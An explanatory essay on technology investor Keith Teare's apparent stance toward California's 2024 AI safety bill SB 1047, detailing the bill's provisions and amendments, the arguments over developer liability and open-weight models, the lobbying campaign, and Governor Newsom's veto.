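# Keith Teare's Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill, SB 1047

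## Keith Teare, his newsletter and the bill he opposed

Keith Teare is a technology entrepreneur and investor who writes the weekly newsletter *That Was The Week*. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties and legal liability on the companies that build the largest AI models. Its full title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, where "frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, the legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill changed a good deal between May and the end of August, and some of the arguments about it make sense only if one knows which version the speaker meant.

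### Teare before the bill

Teare has worked in internet businesses since the early days of the web. An encyclopedia entry, *Keith Teare*, credits him with a part in Cyberia, the UK's first internet café, in the internet provider Easynet, and in RealNames, a multilingual internet addressing system. He later founded Archimedes Labs, the Palo Alto incubator where the technology news site TechCrunch began, and chaired Accelerated Digital Ventures, a British investment company. Open to Debate's *Keith Teare* also lists two books and regular writing for TechCrunch.

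Teare founded and now runs SignalRank, which uses algorithms to choose startups at Series B, usually a company's second big round of venture capital. Reletter's *SignalRank Update* reports that 172 companies qualified in 2025. Teare therefore has a financial interest in how venture-backed startups do, but that interest is only loosely connected to SB 1047. The bill's duties began at $100 million of computing for a single model, and few Series B companies spend anything close to that. They are much more likely to build on someone else's model, so the bill would have affected them mainly by changing the supply of such models.

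Each issue of *That Was The Week* opens with an editorial in which Teare gives his own view. He also reprints articles by other people that he may disagree with, so only the editorials and what he says himself are good evidence of what he thinks. Reletter's *That Was The Week* shows that recent issues come with a summary of that week's video transcript. On Fridays he discusses the news with the broadcaster Andrew Keen on Keen's podcast, Keen On America. Keen's books include *The Internet Is Not the Answer*, which suggests that he is the more sceptical of the two about technology.

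The show discussed AI regulation before SB 1047 existed. An episode from May 2023 presented talk of regulating AI as absurd and impractical. Another, undated, was described as a discussion of how AI is "now unstoppable", and in episode 1762 Teare conceded that AI might be the most important development in technology since the internet. The episode descriptions are about a sentence long and may not be in Teare's own words. They are consistent with him thinking that AI was very important, inevitable and poorly suited to legislation, but they offer little argument and don't address any particular law.

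### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) reached Newsom in the version both houses approved at the end of August. Its main duties fell on developers of "covered models". An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that a computer adjusts during training, and the amount of arithmetic in the training is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. Until 2027, a model was covered only if its training both took more than 10^26 operations and would have cost over $100 million at average cloud prices.

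The price of computing determines which of the two conditions matters. A cost of $100 million for 10^26 operations works out to $1 per 10^18. While computing costs more than that, the operation count determines whether a model is covered; below that price, the dollar figure does. At 50 cents, for example, a developer could run 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. Cheaper computing would therefore have raised the threshold without any change to the law, and a small company could not have become covered just because chips got better. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, was to reset the operation count every year. It could not change the $100 million, which was adjusted only for inflation.

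The bill also set a high threshold for "critical harm", which developers had to guard against. The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. Other grave harms of comparable severity counted too. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as the contents of a chemistry textbook.

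The bill required the developer to write a safety and security protocol, a plan for managing these risks, before training started. The plan had to set out protections, a testing procedure and the conditions for shutting the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer then had to follow the plan, put senior staff in charge of it, review it yearly and publish it. The developer could black out passages only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and the state Attorney General could see the full plan on request.

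The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. Makers of open-weight models publish the parameters so that anyone can run or modify them, and the duty did not cover copies that other people ran on their own computers.

More duties applied before release. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, keep test records good enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model at all. Then came the continuing obligations:

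- a yearly statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior;
- a report to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights;
- from 2026, a yearly audit by an outside firm, with a published report.

The bill also required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to cut them off.

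The whistleblower section applied more broadly than the rest of the bill. It protected employees who went to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner with reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the safety rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied even if the model was too small to be covered by the rest of the bill, and even if the employer had broken no law. "Employee" included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send whoever complained a monthly update.

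The Attorney General was the bill's main enforcer and could bring a civil suit. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that is $10 million and then $30 million; for a billion-dollar training run, it is $100 million and then $300 million. The Attorney General could seek these penalties only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and an injunction, which is a court order requiring or forbidding an action. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court was to consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously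 the developer had investigated the risks, though none of these factors was conclusive. A developer could not use a contract to shift its liability to customers.

### How the bill changed between May and August

The Senate first passed SB 1047 on 21 May 2024, by 32 votes to 1, according to Tech Policy Press. The Assembly, the legislature's other house, amended it in June and again, heavily, in August. The Assembly then passed the bill by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the changes by 30 to 9, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. These votes took place on 28 and 29 August, and Newsom had until 30 September to decide, as Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) noted. Votes against the bill in the Senate rose from one to nine even though the amendments had softened it.

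The table compares the two texts. The May column is based on the California Legislature's 5 June amendments, which show old phrases next to their replacements, so its finer details are less certain than those in the August column.

| | Passed by the Senate in May | Final text in August |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance; no minimum cost | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million |
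| Perjury | Yearly certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, with no perjury clause |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Existing Government Operations Agency, with a new Board of Frontier Models to approve its rules |
| Standard | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, in order to escape most duties | Reasonable care |
| Civil penalties | No need to show harm | Only after harm or with an imminent risk |
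| Injunctions | Only after harm or with an imminent risk | No such condition in the bill; general California law applies |
| Derivative models | No amount of fine-tuning shifted responsibility | Large fine-tuning runs costing over $10 million shifted it |

Under the performance test in the first row, the early bill covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, according to *Thoughts on SB 1047*. A given level of performance tends to get cheaper as training methods improve, so the test would have covered models with smaller and smaller budgets over time. The June amendments replaced it with the $100 million floor. The complaint that SB 1047 would catch startups is therefore fair about the May text but weak about the August text, at least for the bill's direct duties.

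The standard of care changed three times. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the March text, already contains the "reasonably exclude" wording. A developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" before training if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, which was a demanding test for a model that did not yet exist. The 5 June amendments changed the phrase to "provide reasonable assurance" and added that this did not mean full certainty. Changes later that month removed the exemption, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes. In August the standard became "reasonable care", the ordinary test in negligence cases. Nathan Calvin, who was counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained this last change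 in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as a concession that models behave in unexpected ways and that nobody can foresee every harm. Calvin was describing his own side's retreat, but the final text supports his account.

Until August, the bill required the officer certifying a company's compliance to do so under penalty of perjury, a crime. The August amendments removed that requirement and created no new criminal liability. Calvin pointed out that signing a false statement would still have been risky, because existing law on giving false documents to a public agency continued to apply.

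The Frontier Model Division would have been a new office in the state's Department of Technology that reviewed certifications, issued safety guidance, advised the Attorney General on possible violations and charged developers fees to cover its costs. In June the committee moved it to the Government Operations Agency and put a five-member board above it. The August amendments abolished the division, gave its main tasks to the agency and enlarged the board to nine members. Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, argued in *SB 1047 is Amended* that the division survived "in all but name". He had a point about the functions, since the state could still update the operation count and issue safety guidance. But he said the board would write that guidance, while in the final text the agency writes it and the board approves it.

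The August changes restricted the state's power to seek penalties before any harm occurs, but loosened the bill's wording on injunctions. Under the June text, the Attorney General could seek a penalty from 2026 on for a violation alone, such as a missing protocol, but could get an injunction only after harm or in the face of an imminent risk. By the end of August, penalties required harm or imminent risk, and the bill listed injunctions without that condition. Calvin's overview calls this a simplification, on the ground that California courts already grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. That is a real limit, though it comes from outside the bill. The final bill therefore let the state go to court before a disaster, but did not let it fine a developer that had hurt nobody and endangered nobody.

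Some changes made the bill stricter. The May text called for audits, with outside auditors "as appropriate". A summer version, the California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, required yearly outside audits from 2028, and the final text moved the date up to 2026. In August the bill also began to require that the developer publish its safety and security protocol, which it previously only had to send to the division.

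The last row of the table concerns derivative models, meaning copies and modified versions of a covered model. Companies often "fine-tune" an existing model by training it further on new data. In the Senate's version, the result remained a derivative however much training the second company added, and the original developer had to take precautions against its misuse. Under the 5 June amendments, responsibility would have passed to the second company once its added training reached 25 percent of the computing used for the original. Later in June a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations replaced the percentage, and the August amendments added the $10 million minimum. The switch to a fixed figure matters most for the biggest models. If the original took 10^27 operations, a quarter of that is 2.5 × 10^26, about eight times the fixed figure, so the later rule would have shifted responsibility after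 much less added training.

Below those limits, the second company had no duties as a developer, and the first still had to take reasonable care over what others might make from its model. The first company was responsible for a resulting harm only if its own model had caused or "materially enabled" it. The bill's final wording defines a fine-tuned derivative as one made with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost that *exceeds* $10 million. Read literally, that excludes cheaper fine-tunes, such as those a hobbyist or a criminal could afford. This is probably a drafting error, but a court would have had to resolve it.

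## Teare's objections to liability and developer duties, spring and summer 2024

Teare's case against SB 1047 is hard to document. No 2024 editorial or quotation has been found in which he discusses the bill, Wiener or the liability of AI developers. The text of his July and August issues, published when debate over the bill was at its height, is also missing. The surviving material from those months shows only his general outlook and a few remarks on related questions.

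The editorial "Hating the Future" came out on 10 May 2024, eleven days before the Senate passed the bill. It is about an Apple advertisement in which a giant press flattens a piano, a guitar and pots of paint into an iPad. A TechCrunch writer had called the ad disgusting. Teare was not offended, and wrote in That Was The Week that "the past must be crushed to release new freedom and creativity". He thought real guitars would survive as a choice rather than a necessity. These are views about nostalgia, and someone could share them and still want outside audits of the largest AI models.

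Teare's editorial from early June was about technology investors choosing between Trump and Biden. He argued that economic growth, which requires investment in technology, would do the most to reduce the deficit, and complained that neither candidate seemed very interested. The same issue of That Was The Week carried "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter in which AI company employees asked for protection when they raise safety concerns, a problem that SB 1047's whistleblower section also addressed. The letter was a reprint, so its inclusion doesn't show what Teare thought of it.

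Andrew Keen's descriptions of their podcast are a little more political. In an episode from around March 2024, Keen On described Teare as believing that history moves inevitably "away from the power of government". On 31 August, two days after the legislature passed SB 1047, the pair discussed France's arrest of Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram. A week later they discussed a suggestion by Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, that governments threaten Elon Musk with arrest over lies and hate on X. According to Keen On (2024), Teare saw this as a sign that American progressives were becoming more authoritarian.

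That is the closest the surviving 2024 material comes to Teare's view on holding a technology company responsible for what its users do. It isn't very close, because Reich wanted to threaten a man with arrest over speech, while SB 1047 mostly provided for civil suits against companies that were careless about mass casualties. Keen's summaries of the 7 and 14 September shows don't mention the bill, although it was on Newsom's desk at the time.

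Teare stated a relevant premise most clearly two years later, in the 2026 Keen On episode *Can Keith Teare Convince Jonathan Rauch That AI Is Benign?* He said that "the dangers are human, not AI", and that it was a mistake to speak of an AI in itself. He wasn't talking about SB 1047, and it would be unfair to infer from one remark that he had a full legal argument in 2024. But the same premise underlies an objection that many of the bill's opponents did make, that it blamed the maker of a tool for what somebody else did with it.

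### Blaming the toolmaker

The best-known version of this objection came from Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded Google Brain. Ng compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Nobody can tell which by inspecting the motor. Ng concluded that safety is a property of applications, and that lawmakers should regulate those rather than the underlying technology.

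American law already works somewhat like this. The maker of a non-defective component is usually not liable for a dangerous product that another company builds around it, unless the component maker helped design the product. Most state AI laws in 2024 also dealt with uses, such as police facial recognition or decisions about loans and insurance. The Columbia Journalism Review described SB 1047 as the exception because it dealt with the technology more broadly. It also reported on a letter in which Democratic members of Congress said it was unreasonable to expect developers to control what end users do.

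In *SB 1047 is Amended*, Dean Ball imagined a law from 1984, the year of the first Macintosh, that made computer manufacturers legally responsible for any major harm that anyone accomplished with a computer. Ball thought the computing industry would be worse today if such a law had passed, which is plausible. But the imaginary law is much harsher than SB 1047 because it imposes strict liability, holding manufacturers responsible however careful they were. By the end of August, SB 1047 required reasonable care, and a developer that took it had not broken that duty even if a disaster followed. A fair 1984 equivalent would have applied only to the most expensive computers in the world, only to catastrophes, and only to manufacturers who had neglected sensible precautions. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, Ball described the liability more narrowly, as liability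 for major crimes that third parties commit with a model. That description is closer to the bill, but it still omits that the developer must have failed to take reasonable care.

Ng's motor is a better analogy, but it also fails, because any other motor would work just as well in a bomb. The worry about advanced models is that one might provide what an attacker lacks, such as the expertise to make a pathogen spread. SB 1047 reflected this difference in its "materially enabled" test and its exclusion of information that is easy to find elsewhere, so motor makers would have had little to fear from a similar bill.

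Ng was right, though, that the same capability can be good or bad depending on who has it. A request to find the weak points in a hospital's network looks much the same whether it comes from the hospital's security team or from a criminal. A developer can't train a model to refuse the criminal without making it less useful to the security team. Some safeguards are therefore outside the model, such as checking who the customer is, watching for suspicious patterns of use, and repairing the hospital's software.

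The premise that people are the danger doesn't settle who should be liable, either. Everyone agrees that the attacker is to blame. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, described the bill as protection against AI "being used" for cyberattacks and weapons. The question is whether someone else could have prevented the attack at reasonable cost and should be required to. Courts have long expected carmakers to design for crashes, even though drivers usually cause them. An attacker who does $500 million of damage will also rarely have the money to pay for it.

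The toolmaker argument hardly applies to critical harm that a model causes while acting with little human supervision, because there may be no guilty user to blame instead of the developer. Teare's later remark suggests that he would reject this description and say that a human always sets the system going. That may be true, but if the human asked for something harmless, the developer's precautions matter more, because the user had no bad intention to detect or deter.

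### Wiener's reply, and a stricter alternative

On liability, Wiener argued that existing tort law, which lets people sue for harm that others have wrongfully caused them, already covered more than the bill would. Anyone injured by a carelessly built model could already try to sue its developer, whatever the model cost to train and however small the injury. SB 1047 left enforcement of its liability provisions to the state, and its developer duties applied only to a handful of very expensive models.

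This comparison of scope is correct, but it makes the bill sound more redundant than it was. A victim suing under ordinary law would have to persuade a court that the developer had a duty to guard against a stranger's crime, and courts often don't hold a defendant responsible for someone else's deliberate crime unless the defendant should have foreseen it. SB 1047 would have written that duty into statute, specified what evidence of care courts should consider, and allowed the Attorney General to act on an imminent risk before anyone was hurt. Opponents could therefore fairly say that the bill increased a large developer's legal exposure, but not that it created liability where there had been none.

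In a February 2024 interview with Semafor, *California leads in US efforts to rein in AI*, Wiener explained why he thought existing law was not enough. The interviewer pointed out that companies were already restricting their models for fear of lawsuits. Wiener replied that some labs took safety less seriously than others, that outsiders didn't know exactly what any of them were doing, and that there had to be a standard. This is consistent with the tort-law reply if the bill was mainly meant to make developers act before a disaster, with liability as the backstop.

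Some legal scholars thought that even this was too lenient. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued for strict liability for some harms from advanced AI. Under a negligence rule, the victim has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken and didn't. That is difficult when the developer knows far more about the model than anyone else, and when the best known precautions might not be enough. A developer could take every precaution its competitors take, cause a catastrophe and owe no damages. Strict liability would give it a reason to look for new precautions, or to delay a release if it found none.

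A large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the developer, which limits how much liability can make it pay. Weil proposed punitive damages in smaller cases, where the developer can still pay, if the same conduct had also risked something far worse. Strict liability also holds developers responsible even when they took care, which critics such as Ball objected to. SB 1047 was a compromise between Weil's position and Ng's, and its final text was much closer to ordinary negligence law than its reputation suggested.

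### Can a developer show that a model is safe?

The other main dispute was about developers' duties before release. Testers can show that a model is dangerous by getting it to produce a working plan for an attack. If they don't succeed, that is weaker evidence that the model is safe, because their methods and time are limited and somebody may later find a better way of prompting the model, connect it to new software, or train it further.

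This was a serious problem for the "reasonably exclude" standard in the version that the Senate passed in May. Ng complained during this period that no developer could guarantee the absence of misuse. His complaint has much less force against the August text, under which a developer had to judge whether an unreasonable risk remained. Engineers make similar judgments about bridges and aircraft without proving that nothing can go wrong. But they have decades of failures to learn from, and in 2024 nobody had an established method for deciding how much risk from a frontier model was unreasonable.

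In KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, Senator Wiener said that the bill simply required the labs to perform the safety testing they had publicly promised. That is a good reply to a company that says testing is impossible, but it covers only part of the bill. A company can change a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient, and breaking one does not normally lead to an outside audit or a suit by the Attorney General.

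The duties were hardest to meet for open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, block an account, or fix a weakness after release. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of this for other people's copies. Those people can also remove the model's trained refusals with further training, which costs very little compared with the original training run. So a developer of an open-weight model would have had to test what the model could do after somebody had tampered with it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Controversial SB-1047 AI Bill Has Silicon Valley on High Alert* listed tests for "unsafe post-training modifications" among the bill's main requirements.

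In February, in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, Ball had claimed that the bill would effectively outlaw new open source models. That is too strong for the August version, which put no developer duties on cheaper models and let a company publish the weights of a covered model if it had taken reasonable care and no unreasonable risk remained. But the last condition would have been harder to meet for published weights, because they can never be recalled. If models became dangerous enough, it would have amounted to a ban on publishing the weights of the most capable ones, which supporters of the bill would say was intended.

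### A startup, an open-weight model and a $600 million attack

Suppose a large company spends $200 million on computing to train an open-weight model. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the training takes 2 × 10^26 operations, so the bill covers the model. A startup downloads the weights and spends $2 million on fine-tuning. One of the startup's customers then uses the modified model to attack a power grid and does $600 million of damage, enough to count as a critical harm.

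The startup would have owed none of SB 1047's developer duties, so it could not have been penalized for breaching them. Those duties applied only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Its $2 million would have bought 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifteenth of the required number. If computing became fifteen times cheaper, $2 million would buy enough operations, but the startup would still be spending too little to qualify. The grid's owner could still sue it for ordinary negligence, with or without SB 1047.

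The large company had to test the model, including for how others might modify it, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place before publishing the weights. If it did so, it would owe no penalty, despite the attack. If it didn't, and that failure led to the damage, the maximum penalty would be 10 percent of its computing cost, or $20 million, for a first violation and 30 percent, or $60 million, for a later one. A court that treated poor testing and missing safeguards as two successive violations could in principle have imposed a total of $80 million.

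The penalty would have been small compared with the harm, but the Attorney General could also seek damages, which would have worried the company's lawyers more. Damages had no such percentage cap and could have reached $600 million or more, plus punitive damages.

They would also have had a defence, because the definition of a derivative model, read literally, leaves out the startup's cheap version, apparently through a drafting error. The Attorney General would probably have replied that the company failed earlier, when it released the original model without properly considering how cheaply others could modify it.

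So the startup's real exposure to SB 1047 was indirect. It needed the large company to keep publishing weights, and a company facing a possible $600 million claim over a model it gave away might have decided to stop. That risk would have depended on what courts accepted as reasonable care for an open-weight release. The bill listed factors for courts to consider but gave no example of a release that would meet the standard.

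## The Silicon Valley campaign and Newsom's veto, August to October 2024

The campaign against SB 1047 started before August and grew louder as the bill came closer to passing. Much of the organising came from Andreessen Horowitz, one of Silicon Valley's biggest venture capital firms, and Y Combinator, which gives new startups money and training in return for shares.

After the veto, Andrew Ng used *A victory for innovation and open source* to thank the people he thought had done most to defeat the bill. He credited Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz with organising "significant community efforts" and Garry Tan with bringing in Y Combinator, which Tan runs. He said Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, and her institute there had "connected with politicians". Ng also named Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Roelof Botha.

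Some opponents said they wanted stricter rules. An *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto SB 1047 called for "higher standards" in AI safety law and described the bill as "fraught with unintended consequences". Both people who favoured regulation and people who wanted none could sign it.

The August amendments won over few opponents. One joked in From the New World's *The endgame of California's anti-AI* that the bill had gone from nuking Silicon Valley three times to "only nuking it twice". He or she also accused Wiener of holding back changes he could have made in April to control the story. The accusation is weak, because the June amendments had already added the $100 million floor that exempted startups from the bill's main duties.

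Opposition from Newsom's own party probably mattered most to him. On 15 August eight of California's Democratic members of Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, wrote to ask him to veto the bill if it passed. Wiener's biggest set of amendments came out the same day, so the letter can hardly have taken them into account. The next day Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill, calling it well-intentioned but ill informed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, summed up her statement in *AI #78* as "Local Nvidia investor expresses opinion", a joke about her family's shares in the AI chipmaker that didn't answer her criticism.

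Meta and Google had sent Wiener their objections earlier in the summer. In August, OpenAI argued in a letter, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, that the federal government should set AI policy "rather than a patchwork of state laws". Wiener replied that he would also prefer Congress to act, but doubted that it would. No states had passed conflicting rules for frontier models by then, which weakened OpenAI's argument. Congress wasn't close to passing a law, so the practical alternative to SB 1047 was no binding rule.

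### The supporters, and Anthropic's letter

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped make modern neural networks work, backed the bill. LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with them, opposed it. Kohler and Klaus (2024) wrote in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that the bill had exposed divisions within the AI community, and these three researchers are a good example. They knew the technology about equally well, which suggests that something other than technical knowledge divided the two sides.

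The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just spent two years at OpenAI, supported the bill, which OpenAI opposed, in *In Support of SB 1047*. Elon Musk said it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. His company xAI was training very large models, so the bill's duties would probably have applied to it. He was also in a bitter dispute with OpenAI and may have enjoyed taking the other side.

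Anthropic, an AI developer founded by former OpenAI staff, took the most carefully qualified position. In July it offered support only if Wiener changed the bill, objecting particularly to penalties before any harm had happened and to the new Frontier Model Division. Wiener made most of the changes it asked for. He said in Zeff's *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (2024) that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and believed he had addressed the company's core concerns. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain of this and still found parts of the text worrying or unclear. Campaigners often described this as support for the bill, which overstates what the company wrote.

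Those concessions lost Wiener some goodwill among people who wanted a tougher law. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said the day of the amendments "broke my heart", though he still urged Newsom to sign in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*. He quoted the ethicist Carissa Véliz's summary that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. That overstates the loss, since the final text still allowed a suit over an imminent risk. Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha, who run a nonprofit that campaigns for AI transparency, had given up on the bill. They wrote in *California SB 1047* (2024) that the tech lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog".

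The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gave the vote as 49 to 15, while BillSponsor lists it as 48 to 16. In September, more than 4,000 people called the governor's office in support and more than 7,000 signed a petition, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. The Los Angeles Times editorial board also endorsed the bill, Mowshowitz noted in *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* listed actors and unions among the supporters.

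### Did the bill serve the largest AI companies?

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. Anthropic came to support it only after winning changes, and without much enthusiasm. Their reactions suggest that the bill was not written to benefit the largest developers, though some critics of AI regulation argue that big companies want such rules because they burden smaller rivals.

The bill's origins don't fit the theory well either. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story* traces Wiener's interest partly to a woman who hadn't known that states had senators and worked out her pitch in the car on the way to his office. This account comes from the bill's supporters, but it would be a strange story to invent about a law that Google wanted.

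A company can oppose a law and still gain from it. Suppose that writing protocols, paying auditors and keeping test records cost every covered developer $2 million a year. That is 2 percent of a $100 million training budget but only 0.2 percent of a $1 billion one. The smaller developer is at a disadvantage, but the larger one may still prefer no law and save its $2 million. So the big companies' opposition is good evidence that they didn't ask for the bill, but weaker evidence about whom it would have helped.

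The businesses most likely to lose out in this way were well-funded developers just above the $100 million threshold. Startups below it had no such costs, and a few technology companies much smaller than Google, including Notion and Imbue, supported the bill. Meta had a different problem because it published the weights of its best models. The duty to guard against other people's modifications would have burdened it more than rivals that kept their models on their own servers. If SB 1047 favoured anyone, it favoured developers of closed models over those of open ones, though OpenAI, which had the most to gain from this, opposed the bill.

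### Where Teare stood

There is no known evidence that Teare took part in the campaign, whether by signing a letter, lobbying, giving money or otherwise. Ng didn't name him, but said there were "far too many others to name".

Teare did feature at least one leading opponent of the bill. In late March 2024, That Was The Week chose a talk by Ng at an event held by the venture firm Sequoia as its video of the week. The issue's table of contents doesn't mention SB 1047, and featuring the talk doesn't mean Teare agreed with it. No reprint of an article against the bill has been found.

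Teare made an argument in early April 2024 that Andreessen and Tan would have agreed with. His editorial contrasted China's official talk of building the future through innovation with the subjects that dominated American debate, listing regulation first. He added that startups were the exception to this pessimism because people in the Bay Area assumed that innovation should speed up.

Another editorial, "DOJ - Shame on Us", shows where Teare might have differed from the campaign against SB 1047, which presented itself as the defender of small companies and open-source developers. In it he defended Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, which the Department of Justice had just sued for illegally protecting a monopoly. Teare thought the government was stretching the meaning of words because the law gave it no real case. He also recalled his earlier piece calling for the sacking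 of Lina Khan and Gary Gensler, who then ran the federal agencies responsible for competition and for financial markets. His objection to government action doesn't seem to have depended on the size of the company.

Teare's complaint about the Apple case also doesn't fully apply to SB 1047. He accused officials of punishing conduct that existing law allowed. Wiener was asking a legislature to change the law, as that complaint implies officials should. Teare could still have disliked the bill, probably for the broader reasons in his April editorial, but he would have needed a different argument.

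### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, a day before his deadline. In California, a bill that the governor neither signs nor vetoes becomes law, so he had to veto it to stop it. The legislature could have overridden him with two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had won 30 votes in the Senate but only 48 in the Assembly, and California's legislators had not overridden a governor for more than forty years.

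In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz reproduced the governor's message in full, interspersed with his own comments. Where Newsom described the bill as requiring "certain safeguards and policies", Mowshowitz commented that this mostly meant having a policy, disclosing it and following it. Newsom objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. He thought the important question was whether to regulate according to the cost and amount of computing behind a model, or according to a system's actual risks, whatever it cost. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so.

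Newsom was right that size is an imperfect guide. A model trained only on biological data might cost a few million dollars and still be more useful for designing a pathogen than a general model that cost a hundred times as much. SB 1047's $100 million floor, which was there because people had complained that the bill would catch startups, would have excluded such a model. Newsom faulted the bill for being too narrow, but the May version's test of expected performance, which ignored cost, was closer to what he said he wanted. Wiener had dropped that test to satisfy critics.

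Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and instead applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. His objection resembles Ng's view that lawmakers should regulate applications. That approach works well for software that decides who gets a loan, because the lender knows what the software is for, but it works badly for weapons because attackers won't tell regulators what they are using a system for.

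Newsom's last main point was that any law must rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities are developing. He cited work by the federal AI Safety Institute and risk studies by his own agencies. But he agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he called for enforceable consequences for bad actors. He also rejected OpenAI's central argument by saying that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

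His record that month was consistent with this. He signed laws requiring companies to disclose information about their training data and requiring watermarks on AI-generated content, according to Friedland's *Governor Newsom vetoes sweeping AI regulation SB 1047* (2024). He also signed two bills protecting performers from AI copies of themselves, GZERO Media reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*. By his office's count, he signed 17 AI bills in all. Consumer Watchdog's *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It* accused him of listening to "the Metas, Googles, and OpenAIs of the world". Newsom also asked Fei-Fei Li, whom Ng had just thanked for helping to defeat SB 1047, to join other experts in advising the state on AI safeguards.

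In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". He thought Newsom's criticisms contradicted each other, since they faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and he rejected as absurd the suggestion that the bill ignored the evidence. The criticisms are less contradictory than he claimed, because a law can cover too few dangerous models and too many harmless uses at once. But Newsom didn't describe a better test, and it isn't obvious how anyone could measure a model's "actual risks" without first requiring its developer to test it. It was harder to answer Wiener's other complaint, quoted in The Dynamist, that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

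### Teare and Newsom compared

Teare may well have written about the veto, but no statement by him about it has been found. His newsletters from late September and early October are missing, and Keen On lists no episode with him between 21 September and 4 October.

His two mid-September shows were about other things. On 14 September he told Keen that optimism is a "false God", because people have a responsibility to build a better future instead of hoping for one. Keen On described this as echoing Gary Marcus, who had been on the programme the day before and wanted Newsom to sign SB 1047. Teare and Marcus both thought people could choose what AI would become, but Marcus concluded that governments should help make the choice. On 20 September Teare and Keen discussed NotebookLM, a Google product that generates realistic conversations between artificial voices, and agreed that it would change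 how people think about trust and truth. The description of their year-end show on Keen On America covers the spread of AI and Trump's alliance with Silicon Valley billionaires, but not the bill.

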